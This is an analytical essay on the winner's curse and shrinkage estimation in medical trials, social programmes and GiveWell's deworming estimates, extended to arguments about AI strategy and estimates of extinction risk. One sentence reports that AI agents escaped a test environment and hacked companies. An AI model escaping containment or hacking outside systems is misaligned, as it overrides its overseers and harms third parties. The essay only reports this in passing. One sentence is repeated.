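Suppose programmes raise test scores by 2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 3 points. One programme has had a small trial and another a large one.

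| | Small trial | Large trial |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated gain (points) | 12 | 7 |
| Standard error | 6 | 1 |
| Share of variance that is real | 20% | 90% |
| Corrected gain | 4 | 6.5 |

The correction reverses the order of the two programmes. The one with the small trial still has about a one in five chance of being better, which may be a good reason to test it again.

If the prior is right, this also removes the optimizer's curse. The corrected value is the average true effect of all programmes with that estimate and standard error. Andrews and colleagues point out that the estimates alone determine which option wins, so someone who has already taken them into account learns nothing more from knowing the winner. A funder who picks the programme with the highest corrected value will sometimes be disappointed and sometimes pleasantly surprised, but the errors will average out to zero. In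 a related result, Van Zwet and Cator proved that the average error in the size of the corrected estimates shrinks towards zero as the selection narrows to more and more extreme results.

### When the prior is wrong

An error in the prior changes the corrected estimate most when the evidence is weakest. If reading programmes actually have no effect on average, the small trial's corrected gain should be 2.4 points instead of 4, but the large trial's should be 6.3 instead of 6.5. If the average is right but true effects vary only half as much as the funder assumed, the small trial's corrected gain should be 2.6 points. In both cases the funder's estimate of 4 points is too high, but it is much closer to the correct figure than the original 12 points.

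*Bayesian Approaches to Designing Replication Studies* (2022) notes that a completely flat prior, which treats all effects as equally plausible, produces no shrinkage, while a prior concentrated at zero shrinks every estimate to zero. Someone who takes a raw estimate literally is in effect using the flat prior.

The shape of the prior matters too. Andrews and colleagues used data from the 50 largest US commuting areas to simulate choosing neighbourhoods where poor children go on to earn more. Researchers often assume that neighbourhoods' true effects follow a bell curve and estimate its width from the data. In the simulations, this reduced the winner's curse but didn't remove it. The resulting intervals contained the true value between 1% and a little over 80% of the time, depending on the area, and tended to do so least often where the bell curve fitted badly.

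### A prior from the Cochrane trials

For medical treatments, van Zwet and colleagues took the prior from 23,747 Cochrane trials, whose true signal-to-noise ratios they had described with four bell curves. To correct a new trial's estimate, a statistician divides it by its standard error to get a z-value, then calculates the probability that each curve produced that value. Each curve implies its own amount of shrinkage, and the statistician averages the four amounts, weighted by those probabilities.

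Calculating from the published curves gives the following shares.

| z-value | Share of the estimate to keep |
|---|---|
| 1 | 56% |
| 1.96 (just significant) | 63% |
| 3 | 73% |
| 4 | 81% |
| 6 | 90% |

The discount shrinks as the result becomes more convincing. A single bell curve with the same overall variance would discount every estimate by 19%, which is too little for a barely significant result and too much for an overwhelming one.

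The Cochrane correction would have reduced the benefit in the 2001 septic-shock trial from 16 fewer deaths per hundred patients to about 11, still far more than the later trials found. Shrinkage allows for the usual amount of luck in a result like this one, but it can't allow for unusually good luck or for improvements in ordinary care after the trial ended.

The method uses only the z-value from the trial. Its prior is symmetrical around zero, partly because the choice of which treatment to subtract from the other is arbitrary. The method therefore does not account for any tendency for new treatments to beat old ones.

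An obvious objection is that a new trial isn't a random draw from the Cochrane database. A cardiologist testing a drug with a well-understood mechanism may see no reason to average it with thousands of trials of unrelated treatments. Van Zwet and colleagues expect this complaint from both frequentists, who may prefer to think of the trial as one of infinitely many repetitions of itself, and Bayesians, who may want a prior that contains more specific knowledge. They offer their result as an addition to other analyses, and suggest that someone with good grounds for optimism can treat it as a lower bound on the probability of success, and someone with grounds for pessimism as an upper bound. *Bayesians moving from defense to offense* (2023) describes the reference population as trials that are, or could have been, in the database.

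Ignoring the database and taking the raw estimate literally is also an assumption, because it amounts to using a flat prior. A narrower set of trials, such as those of similar heart drugs, may well give a better prior than the whole database if there are enough of them to estimate it.

A narrower set of trials, such as those of similar heart drugs, may well give a better prior if it includes enough trials to estimate one.

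Tests of shrinkage on real data are encouraging. *Meta analysis with a single trial* found through cross-validation, which checks predictions against held-back data, that a prior on the treatment effect improved estimates of the overall effect as much as doubling the sample size would. Coey and Cunningham, in *Improving Treatment Effect Estimators Through Experiment Splitting*, learned how much to shrink by splitting each experiment and using one part to predict the other. In 226 tests of changes to Facebook's News Feed, this reduced the mean squared prediction error by 44%.

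### Corrections that need no prior

Andrews and colleagues developed a correction that uses only the results from which the winner was picked. Their main example is JOBSTART, a trial of job training for high-school dropouts at 13 American sites in the 1980s. At 12 sites, the effects on earnings were small or uncertain. At the thirteenth, in San Jose, participants earned over $6,500 more than the control group in the third and fourth years. The government then tried the San Jose model at 12 new sites, where participants earned $1,135 less than the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

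This looks like a typical case of the winner's curse. In simulations based on the JOBSTART data, the estimate for the winning site was too high nearly 90% of the time, typically by almost $2,000. Its 95% confidence interval contained the true effect less than 82% of the time.

San Jose could win only if its estimate exceeded the runner-up's, so Andrews and colleagues treat its estimate as a draw from a bell curve cut off below the runner-up's. Their corrected estimate is the true effect that would make the observed estimate the median of this cut-off curve. The correction lowers the estimate a lot and makes the interval very wide when the runner-up is close behind, but it changes almost nothing when the winner is far ahead.

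San Jose was far ahead, and the correction changed its estimate by at most $3. Andrews and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse alone can't explain the failure at the new sites. The San Jose centre had unusual strengths, such as close ties to local employers, and it had also done well in a separate trial with single mothers. The team had to reconstruct the original standard errors, which no longer exist, and this weakens the analysis. The true errors would have to be at least 1.72 times as large as the reconstructed ones to change the conclusion, and errors that large would contradict the significance levels in the original report.

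The team estimated that real differences made up only a little over a quarter of the variance among the 13 sites, so shrinkage with a bell-curve prior would have removed most of a typical site's lead. But 13 sites are too few to show whether there are occasional exceptional sites, and the second trial suggests that San Jose was one.

A guarantee that holds for each particular winner can require very wide intervals. Andrews and colleagues usually recommend a hybrid method, which guarantees only that the intervals are right on average across whichever options win. The table shows the results for the neighbourhoods they studied, with the gain measured in children's adult income rank.

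| Method | Average estimated gain (percentile points) | Average width of interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 12.25 | 1.13 |
| Hybrid | 10.27 | 3.58 |
| Guaranteed for each winner | 8.19 | 21.46 |

Newer methods try to narrow these intervals. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, add a little randomness to the choice of winner, which shortens the intervals while choosing almost as well. No correction is best for every purpose. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, found in simulations that the uncorrected estimate did best when the options differed greatly, and that other methods did better when the options were similar.

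### A fresh sample

The simplest remedy is to choose the winner with one set of data and estimate its effect with another. The luck that helped it win doesn't carry over to the second set, so the second estimate is unbiased. An existing dataset can be split in half to do this, but the choice is then worse because it uses less data. In the JOBSTART simulations, choosing a site with half the data reduced the average true effect of the chosen site by $514, or about 26%.

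Collecting new data after the choice avoids that loss. Some drug trials do this in two stages, dropping the weaker treatments after the first. *Adjusting for treatment selection in phase II/III clinical trials* describes an estimator that combines the unbiased second-stage result with a shrunken first-stage result.

A replication is unbiased only if the replicators would report it whatever it showed. Suppose the true effect is one standard error, and replicators publish every result except those that point the wrong way. Even this seemingly mild selection makes the published replications overstate the effect by 29% on average. The same problem arises if ten teams repeat a study and readers hear only about the most successful replication, because chance probably inflated its result.

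### Karnofsky's case against literal estimates

Charities rarely have thousands of comparable trials to draw on, but Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, argued in *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally* (2011) that donors should still shrink their estimates. He was criticizing people who multiply several rough guesses, reason that the result is as likely to be too low as too high, and give to whichever charity has the highest figure.

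One of Karnofsky's examples is a website that ranks beers. It gives every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score, which was 3.66 out of 5, and then adds the real ones. A beer with ten five-star reviews therefore scores 4.33, and one with a hundred scores 4.88. Karnofsky thought this was sensible, but noted that the site had no formal reason for choosing ten imaginary reviews over one or a hundred, and that its rankings had changed dramatically when it changed the number.

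He also applied the formula to extravagant claims. Suppose the values of a person's possible actions have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and someone claims that one action is worth X, with an error whose standard deviation is also X. The corrected value is X ÷ (X² + 1). A claim of 1 is corrected to 0.5, a claim of 10 to about 0.1, and a claim of 100 to about 0.01. Above 1, a larger claim has a smaller corrected value because the error grows with the claim.

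The right discount depends on how noisy the estimate is and how far it lies from the prior, so multiplying by an arbitrary 10% or 20% doesn't make the right adjustment. But Karnofsky thought donors could seldom write down a prior for charities, and he preferred to rely on openly stated intuition. He admitted that people can use intuition as an excuse to believe what they want.

The philosopher Toby Ord, commenting on the post, agreed that donors should adjust their estimates but thought the bell curve was the wrong distribution for extreme claims. Another commenter, David Barry, showed how much the prior's width matters. Suppose that saving a life for $100 would put a charity in the top 5% of its field. The typical charity then needs about $4,500 to save a life if the middle 95% of charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, but only $260 if they differ by a factor of 10.

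### Deworming

GiveWell now discounts the individual inputs to its calculations. It takes the evidence for seasonal malaria drugs more or less at face value, but keeps 74% of the measured effect of vitamin A supplements and only 13% of the measured effect of deworming on income, according to its *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* (December 2023).

The deworming figure comes from a single trial in Kenya, which followed children for about 20 years after they received pills against parasitic worms. In *GiveWell's updated estimate of deworming and decay*, Cohen writes that the pooled results imply that treatment raised adult income by about 11%. Based on how deworming might plausibly affect earnings, GiveWell's prior was about 1%, and its corrected estimate is about 1.4%.

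GiveWell reached this figure by informal judgment. In the shrinkage formula, moving from 1% to 1.4% when the trial's estimate is 11% gives the trial a weight of about 4%, as if its standard error were almost five times the standard deviation of the prior. Besides noise, GiveWell's reasons for such a heavy discount are that nobody has replicated the result and that the children's schooling improved too little to explain such a large gain in income.

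The measured benefit also fell over time, from 0.23 on a logarithmic scale after ten years to 0.07 after twenty. When Cohen corrected each follow-up separately, the decline was much smaller, from 1.6% to 1.3%, because shrinkage also reduces differences between noisy estimates. Cohen gave equal weight to two explanations, a real decline and a constant effect measured with noise, and this lowered the estimated total benefit by a further 10%.

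Deworming is so cheap that it can remain cost-effective after these discounts. *Evidence Action's Deworm the World* (GiveWell, 2024) estimated that it was 11 to 15 times as cost-effective as cash transfers in Nigeria and 10 times in one province of Pakistan. GiveWell's *Lookback* (2025), a review of earlier grants in India, gave a best guess of 8 times, with a range from 2 to 16, but did not revisit the effect on income. The case for deworming therefore still depends heavily on the 13% estimate of that effect, and GiveWell acknowledges that it can't tell whether this figure is too high or too low. GiveWell (2017) noted that more research would cost a small fraction of what governments and charities spend on deworming, though the benefits take decades to appear.

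### When the discount is too heavy

Shrinkage makes estimates more accurate on average, but it underestimates exceptional programmes. If a reading programme truly raises scores by 14 points, its estimated gain after shrinkage will average only 4.4 points in small trials with a standard error of 6, and 12.8 points in large trials with a standard error of 1. A funder who suspects that a programme is exceptional should therefore pay for a larger trial rather than discount all small trials less, which would let through many more lucky programmes than exceptional ones.

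An evaluator can also discount the same uncertainty twice. Noah Haber, who won a GiveWell prize for criticizing its methods, proposed ranking programmes by a pessimistic estimate, such as the 20th percentile of the plausible range. GiveWell replied that its inputs already include a discount, so this would penalize uncertain programmes like deworming again. This is right for the inputs GiveWell has adjusted, but it found some that it had not. For example, it had used raw test results to estimate how much insecticide resistance weakens bed nets, and cut their benefit by 59% in Chad but only 14% in neighbouring Nigeria.

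Deworming may be a case of overcorrection. The Unjournal's *Evaluation package* describes a later paper on the same Kenyan participants, which reports that deworming them as children reduced deaths among their own young children by about 22%. If that is right, an estimate based on a 1.4% rise in income leaves out an important benefit. But the paper relies on the same allocation of schools as the income results, so any luck in that allocation could have affected both.

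Shrinking an estimated benefit towards a positive or zero prior mean never turns it into an expected harm, however heavy the discount, because the corrected value always lies between the prior mean and the estimate. The corrected benefit can still fall below the cost of the programme, which is a good reason not to buy it, and the probability of harm can rise. In the small reading trial, that probability is about 7% after correction, compared with 2% if one takes the estimate and its standard error literally.

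After a positive early result, readers have reason to expect harm only if their prior has a negative mean or new evidence appears. If programmes of this kind usually lowered scores by 4 points, the small trial's estimate of 12 would shrink to −0.8. Doctors who read the first trial of tight blood-sugar control in 2001 had no such prior, so discounting its result could at most have reduced the benefit they expected to almost nothing. NICE-SUGAR provided the evidence that the treatment might increase deaths eight years later.

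## Whether arguments for AI strategies are selected in the same way

An AI strategy is a course of action meant to make the development of advanced AI go better, such as a research programme, a policy or a way of deploying models. Nobody can try one strategy in a hundred worlds and another in a hundred more, so people choose among strategies mostly by argument. Something like the winner's curse could still affect the choice if four premises hold:

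1. People consider many strategies, and many arguments for each.
2. Their judgments of how good a strategy is contain large errors.
3. The arguments that spread, attract funding or persuade people to stop looking are the ones with the most favourable judgments.
4. Little later evidence corrects the errors.

It would follow that the arguments people find compelling overstate their case on average, though any particular one could still be right.

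### The case for building advanced AI sooner

One argument OpenAI has made publicly is a good test because it has had prominent supporters, detailed critics and more than three years of events to check it against. In February 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that many people at the company thought the safest combination was an early AGI and a slow takeoff. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI systems that are generally smarter than humans, and the takeoff is the period in which much more powerful systems succeed the first AGI. Altman argued that an early AGI is more likely to bring "a slower takeoff due to less of a compute overhang", in a passage reproduced in the LessWrong forum discussion *Sam Altman: "Planning for AGI and beyond"*.

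Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI. An overhang is compute that they could use but don't. Suppose AI companies stop training larger models for several years while chips keep getting cheaper. When they resume, they can train with far more compute, and their models' abilities may jump. If they instead use new chips as they become available, the supply of chips limits how fast the models improve. Safety researchers and governments then have time to learn from each generation before the next one arrives.

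The argument also depends on researchers learning much more in a month with very powerful models than in a month with weaker ones, because building AGI sooner gives up years before the takeoff to gain time during it.

### Many arguments and large errors

The first premise is easy to accept. Even the idea of an overhang supports several arguments. *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, a LessWrong post, lists four that people use against pausing AI development: that an overhang would make a pause harmful, that it would make a pause less helpful than it looks, that campaigning for a pause would be bad publicity, and that the effort would do more good elsewhere. Slowdowns, international agreements and continued development by cautious companies each have supporters and arguments too.

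Disagreement among well-informed people is the best evidence for the second premise. In the LessWrong discussion of Altman's plan, one commenter put the probability of a very fast takeoff at 1–5%, while others criticized Altman for not taking that possibility seriously enough. Since they disagree about whether a very fast takeoff is likely, some of them must be badly wrong about how much a slower one is worth pursuing.

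Estimates of what is at stake vary even more. Thorstad's *The scope of longtermism* cites estimates of the expected number of future lives ranging from about 10^13 to 10^55. Multiplying a small reduction in extinction risk by one of these numbers can give almost any answer, depending on which number is used.

A single missing consideration can also reverse a conclusion about what to do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls these crucial considerations. The overhang argument is an example. More time to prepare seems to favour slowing down, but a growing stock of unused compute seems to favour continuing. If a pause would slow chip production, slowing down looks better again. But if companies would keep buying chips to run the models they already have, chip production might hardly slow, which favours continuing. Someone who stops after any of these steps will have a clear recommendation, but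 its direction may be wrong as well as its size.

### Which arguments people hear

The third premise is about how arguments reach an audience. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, pointed out in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007) that the weight of a true statement as evidence depends on how the speaker selected it.

Suppose ten considerations bear on a strategy. Each has a two-thirds chance of favouring the strategy if the strategy is good, and an even chance if it is bad. A listener who initially thinks the strategy is as likely to be good as bad hears three favourable considerations.

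| How the speaker chose what to mention | Probability that the strategy is good |
|---|---|
| Picked three at random, and all happened to be favourable | 70% |
| Looked for three favourable ones and found them | 51% |
| Mentioned every favourable one, and there were only three | 12% |

The speaker tells the truth in all three cases. In the second, the considerations provide almost no evidence, because a speaker who looks for three favourable ones will nearly always find them.

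Altman's position gave people reason to suspect this kind of filtering. Gregory Lewis, in *Beware Surprising and Suspicious Convergence* (2016), imagines someone who argues that giving to the opera is the best way to support the arts, and then tells a listener who cares about human welfare that it is also the best way to improve human welfare. This could be true, but it would be a remarkable coincidence, and a fondness for opera more likely explains the claim. A company that makes its money by building advanced AI quickly, and concludes that building it quickly is also safest, is claiming a similar convergence. One LessWrong commenter suspected "a post-hoc rationalization of the thing Sam wanted to do anyway". Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, compared the company to an oil firm that keeps pumping while promising to do everything right about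 the climate later.

The suspicion grew a year later, when the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was seeking up to $7 trillion to make more AI chips. Garrison Lovely's *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* (2024) doubted the figure but noted that even 1% of it would nearly double the previous year's spending on chip-making equipment. More chips would tend to increase the overhang that Altman had given as a reason to hurry. Someone replied that a simpler explanation than bias was that Altman might think faster progress is good for people alive today, even at some risk.

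All of this affects how much to trust what Altman says, but it doesn't show that the overhang argument is wrong, because a motivated person can find a correct argument. A defender of the argument on LessWrong reasoned, without relying on Altman's sincerity, that chips will get cheaper whatever OpenAI does, so a ban on large training runs is bound to leave compute unused.

Arguments may also spread because they are short. *A Case Against Strong Longtermism* criticizes the view that the best actions are those that most improve the far future, and raises the concern that this view fits in a sentence or two, while the reply consists of many weak points that are hard to summarize. The claim that a pause in AI development would lead to a sudden jump in capabilities later has the same advantage over a list of reasons why it might not.

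People who stop inquiring once they have a satisfying answer add to the problem, much like a committee that ends a trial when the results look good, but without a stopping rule or a statistician. Nobody keeps a register of arguments about AI strategy, however, so nobody can count how many weak ones faded and how many spread. The third premise is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly examples like these. Arguments can also spread because they are alarming, new or flattering to their audience, and these may not be the arguments that most exaggerate a strategy's value.

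### What later evidence showed about overhangs

Jeffrey Heninger's *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* (2023) provides an indirect test from history. Heninger looked through several hundred graphs of technological progress, from a database with 135 entries and a set of 21 case studies, for cases where something external, such as a war or a law, had halted a technology while its main input kept improving, and progress then caught up quickly.

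The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other purposes. Engineers meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time, and speeds rose very quickly for two years, though not quite to the old trend. Optical cables show a neater pattern of pause and recovery, but that pause had a technical cause, since the next generation of cable needed three improvements at once.

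Heninger suggests several reasons why such examples are rare. Governments seldom repeal a ban completely. Investors and students turn to other fields when a technology is restricted. A pause can also slow progress in the technology's inputs. This matters more for AI than for record-breaking cars, because AI companies buy a large share of the most advanced chips, while the cars use hardly any of the world's jet engines.

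The search is weaker evidence than "several hundred graphs" suggests, because Heninger doesn't count how many of these technologies had an external pause, and only those that did are evidence of what happens after one. A reader on the website of AI Impacts, the research group that published the work, also replied that AI may be unusual. Most technologies depend mainly on research into the technology itself, the reader argued, but AI may be limited by compute, which will keep getting cheaper with or without a pause.

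Overhang-like jumps can also happen without a ban. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) gives the example of the World Wide Web, which spread quickly in the 1990s because homes and offices already had computers, many with modems.

The critic who listed the four arguments instead asked how long companies would need to use up an overhang. If the last stretch before superhuman AI would take only a couple of years, a pause would deprive researchers of valuable time only if companies could catch up within months. The critic thought this unlikely, because a pause would reduce investment in chips, algorithms, tools and training people, which would all take time to rebuild. The critic offered no measurements, and testing the argument would require measuring how quickly companies catch up after a pause.

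No government has since imposed a long pause and lifted it, so the prediction about a jump remains untested. Altman's emphasis has changed, however. In February 2026, according to Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world "not prepared" as AGI feels close* (2026), he said that progress was faster than he had anticipated. In July, after OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two companies, he told reporters that he had talked with White House officials about the "need to pace it as the models get more capable". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) adds that OpenAI helped to word a petition, signed by more than 1,200 employees of AI companies, for an international framework that could slow development. The objections to a slowdown that Axios reports are the money at stake and competition with China, not compute overhang.

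This isn't a clear retraction, because Altman's 2023 plan already expected that developers would need to slow down together at critical moments, and he could say that such a moment has come. Dean Ball, who signed the petition, has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, 2026). Evidence about how hard current models are to contain seems to have changed Altman's mind. The fourth premise therefore holds for the claim about overhangs but less well for the strategy that claim supported, because events can change people's minds about a strategy without testing the original argument for it.

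### Three comparisons with studies, and where they fail

Earlier sections traced inflated results to small samples, unpublished studies and flexible analysis. Each has an inexact counterpart in arguments for AI strategies.

An argument that rests on few independent considerations is like a study with a small sample. The case for building AGI sooner rests mainly on two considerations, the price of chips and the value of time with powerful models, and it gets no stronger when a hundred people repeat it. The case for bed nets against malaria is more robust. Trials show that nets prevent deaths, malaria tends to decline where people receive them, and laboratory work shows that the insecticide kills mosquitoes. If one of these findings turned out to be wrong, the others would still count.

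But considerations are not random draws from a population, so an argument has no standard error, and doubling the number of considerations doesn't reduce the uncertainty by any known amount. One sound argument can settle a question, no matter how many bad ones people rejected first. People can also find a flaw in an argument by thinking about it, whereas thinking about a trial of 200 patients won't reveal which group was luckier. Such scrutiny helps less in AI strategy than in mathematics, because most of the disputed premises are about how companies, governments and future machines will behave, which reasoning alone can't check.

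Unpublished objections are the equivalent of studies left in the file drawer, and the reply to the overhang argument was nearly one of them. The critic wrote it in August 2023, had trouble incorporating feedback, and published it only after people had begun to discuss the subject less. Other objections presumably never appeared. Readers can supply a missing objection themselves, though, which they can't do with a missing trial. Someone who asks what a pause would do to chip production can work out much of the critic's case without reading it. But people are less inclined to look for objections to a conclusion they like.

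Adjustable assumptions in an argument correspond to flexible analysis in a study. *Taboo "compute overhang"* points out that researchers use the term in several ways, and that the choice of definition affects the conclusion. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines it as the extent to which leading companies could quickly improve their systems if they wanted to and were allowed to, especially by using more compute for training. On this definition, companies have little overhang if they always train the largest models they can. A commenter proposed defining it instead as how much more intelligence the first AGI could get from its own compute by improving its software, and thought it followed fairly directly that an earlier AGI would mean a smaller overhang.

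A third definition, which gives the opposite answer, counts an overhang as large if someone could build AGI well before training runs reach the largest size that companies can afford. If AGI came very soon, companies could still make training runs much larger, so building it sooner would mean a larger overhang. A supporter who moves between these definitions can answer each objection without noticing that the claim has changed.

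Readers can usually vary an argument's assumptions themselves, which gives arguments an advantage over trials with flexible analysis. A researcher who changes a trial's main outcome after seeing the data hides the change, and readers can't undo it. An author also ought to revise an argument in response to criticism, provided that they lower the estimate if the new version is weaker.

### Can anyone calculate the discount?

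A statistician can estimate how far to shrink a medical trial's result by looking at thousands of other trials. Christian Smith, who had worked on GiveWell's cost-effectiveness models for over two years, argued in *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) that this is usually impossible for the choices that interest effective altruists, who try to find the most useful ways to give or work. He accepted that the optimizer's curse affects informal judgments as well as explicit estimates, but he objected to the standard remedy of shrinking the estimates.

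A data-based prior requires records of what people expected from many similar projects and what those projects achieved, and nobody has such records for new and speculative causes. Smith considers two substitutes. One is to treat all the possibilities as equally likely. This works if a friend is waiting at a coffee shop one block away and you don't know in which direction. It can fail badly if you want to know the effect of tripling a vitamin dose, and it would be better to ask an expert.

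Karnofsky's other substitute is to rely on an intuitive prior without trying to write it down. Smith finds this reasonable but not Bayesian, since someone who really had a prior could draw it and do the calculation. As an example, he guesses the probability that anyone will emulate a whole human brain in a computer during his lifetime. He starts at 1 in 10,000, changes to 1 in 100, then settles on 1 in 1,000 as a compromise. He calls such numbers "hazy probabilities" and thinks it is a mistake to treat them like the odds of a coin toss.

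He borrows the writer David Chapman's term "wrong-way reduction" for a simple solution that depends on something we don't have, and so leaves us with a harder problem than the original. He advises looking at a question through several models, testing models where results come quickly, learning more about the subject, and putting society in a good position to handle surprises.

The most persistent critic in the discussion replied that anyone can specify a prior, and that a vague probability need not be mistaken for a firm one, because probabilities can differ in how readily new evidence should change them. The same critic asked how Smith would correct for the curse without using probability, at least implicitly, and argued that Smith's advice would be just as good for someone choosing projects at random, who would have no curse to correct for. Counting how many models favour a project is also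 subject to the curse, because the project that looks good under the most models will rank first partly by luck.

Another participant supported Smith with an example about coins. Here is a version with numbers. You want to pick the coin most likely to land heads. You know that one coin lands heads 60% of the time. Another 20 coins are all fair, but you don't know that, and you start by treating every possible bias as equally likely. You toss each of these 20 coins five times. Any that lands heads at least four times will look better to you than the 60% coin, and there is a 98% chance that at least one will. You will therefore pick the best coin less than 2% of the time, compared with almost 5% if you chose at random. The Bayesian correction fails here because of the prior, even though it was carried out correctly.

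GiveWell replied that it had spent some time looking for an explicit adjustment and had found nothing promising, so it would continue to question its research, consult sceptics and pay for studies that might prove it wrong.

Smith's objection seems right about the size of the discount. There is no collection of past AI strategies with known results, and a prior chosen without one could be as misleading as the prior about the coins. The objection is less convincing as a reason to apply no discount, because taking an argument at face value is also an assumption, just like taking a trial's estimate literally.

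Distrusting hazy probabilities is also risky. Smith later wrote that he meant the essay partly to explain, without saying much about AI, why he thought effective altruists were unreasonable to give AGI a decent chance of arriving soon. According to Axios, Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its AI, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code. The guesses Smith distrusted now look much closer to the truth than his own view.

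### Why the overstatement may be smaller, or affect everyone

Critics' arguments are selected too. Readers remember the contradiction between Altman's fear of an overhang and his plan to make more chips because it is striking, much as journals favoured striking refutations in genetics. Heninger summarized the result of the search for overhangs as "No", and that summary spreads more widely than the acknowledgement in the same article that an AI overhang is still plausible. Someone who discounts an argument but not its best-known reply makes the same error in the other direction.

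Doing nothing is also a strategy. In a drug trial, the control group shows what happens without the drug, so a doctor who distrusts the result can fall back on a known outcome. AI policy has no control group. A commenter on *An AI slowdown is better than a pause* responded to the question of how anyone would know when it was safe to end a pause by asking how anyone would know it was safe to continue. Discounting the case for a pause doesn't by itself strengthen the case for carrying on, which depends on predictions that are just as uncertain.

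Errors shared across options weaken the optimizer's curse, and they can arise in AI strategy too. For example, overestimating the number of future lives inflates the value of every way of reducing extinction risk. But many options in AI strategy are opposites, so the same mistake can make one look better and the other look worse. If people overestimate how much unused compute a pause would create, pausing looks worse than it is and hurrying looks better. In Smith and Winkler's example, the curse was worst when errors were opposite.

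A reader of GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* argued that the winner's curse is not a serious problem if people need only a correct ranking and the true values have a thicker tail than the errors. A ranking might be enough for a funder choosing among AI research projects, but a government deciding whether to halt an industry needs to know whether the benefit exceeds the cost. Some AI strategies may well be vastly better than others, but estimates of the stakes differ by 42 orders of magnitude, so the errors have a thick tail too.

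Debate between opponents may partly serve the purpose that replication serves in medicine. The dispute about overhangs exposed the different definitions and raised a specific question about how many months companies would need to catch up, which was progress on Altman's one sentence. But debate works best on claims that someone can show to be false. An argument about a sudden jump after a future pause can survive for years because nobody can refute it. People may also stop discussing it without refuting it, as seems to have happened with the overhang argument by the summer of 2026.

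## Simple models of choosing among threats and strategies

Nobody has the records needed to calculate how far to discount an argument for an AI strategy, but a simple model can show which assumptions the discount depends on. The best-developed model is about threats to humanity. Estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity, often called P(doom), are now common in public debate. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who puts it above 10% within the next decade. People ask about this risk from AI more often than from supervolcanoes partly because earlier rankings put AI near the top. In 2026 titotal, who also wrote the charity simulations, built a model of how much a ranking of threats exaggerates the top one.

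### A hundred threats

In titotal's model, an evaluator considers 100 threats whose true probabilities of causing extinction follow a power law, in which large values are much rarer than small ones. titotal chose an exponent of 2 and a minimum of one in ten million, so on average one threat in ten has a probability above one in a million, and one in a thousand has a probability above one in 10,000.

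The evaluator's estimate is the true probability multiplied by a random factor. Measured in orders of magnitude, the factor follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, so about two-thirds of estimates are within a factor of 100 of the truth. Estimates above 100% count as 100%.

Multiplicative errors are a reasonable assumption here because people often estimate a risk by multiplying several rough guesses. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by titotal, gives a political example. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. The most likely mistake was treating the stages as independent, when a candidate who survives one is more likely to survive the next.

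In one run of the model, the top-ranked threat seemed to have a 6.64% chance of ending humanity, but its true probability was two in ten million. Over several thousand runs, the top estimate was too high by a median factor of about 60,000.

A short calculation gives nearly the same answer. In orders of magnitude, the true probabilities have a standard deviation of only 0.43, compared with 2 for the errors. Real differences therefore supply less than 5% of the variance in the estimates. If both followed bell curves, the highest of 100 estimates would be 2.51 standard deviations above the average. Write t for the standard deviation of the true values and s for that of the errors. The top estimate is then too high, on average, by:

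2.51 × s² ÷ √(t² + s²) orders of magnitude

With titotal's inputs this is 4.9, or a factor of about 80,000. The table shows the results for other inputs, which hold as long as no estimate reaches 100%.

| Standard deviation of true probabilities (orders of magnitude) | Standard deviation of errors (orders of magnitude) | Typical overestimate of the top threat |
|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | 2 | 80,000-fold |
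| 2 | 2 | 3,500-fold |
| 2 | 1 | 13-fold |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2-fold |

### Changing the inputs

titotal varied the inputs one at a time. The overestimate was roughly 1,000-fold with ten threats and a million-fold with 1,000. Considering more threats made the top one look far more dangerous but hardly changed how dangerous it really was. Each extra order of magnitude in the standard deviation of the errors multiplied the overestimate by about 100. Raising the exponent to 4, which makes large threats rarer still, had little effect, and lowering it to 1.5 reduced the overestimate noticeably.

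Even a generally optimistic evaluator, who underestimated every threat 1,000-fold on average, overestimated the top one at least tenfold. The overestimate disappeared only when titotal combined a short list of threats, small errors, strong optimism and a very low exponent.

In another version, half the threats were well studied, with errors of one order of magnitude, and half were speculative, with errors of two orders of magnitude. The top speculative threat typically looked 175 times as dangerous as the top well-studied one, but was actually a quarter as dangerous. Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* rates the risk from AI at 100 times the risk from nuclear war. titotal points out that someone who accepted Ord's figures, but thought the AI figure was much less certain, could reasonably conclude that nuclear war is the bigger threat.

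### Are large threats rare?

The most serious objection is that the model assumes much of its conclusion. With titotal's power law, the chance that any of the 100 threats has a true probability above 1% is about one in a thousand. If the errors are two orders of magnitude, a threat estimated at 10% would then typically have a true probability of less than one in a million. If they were only half an order of magnitude, its true probability would typically be about 3%. One commenter complained that the true threats covered about two orders of magnitude and the errors about eight, which fully explained the result.

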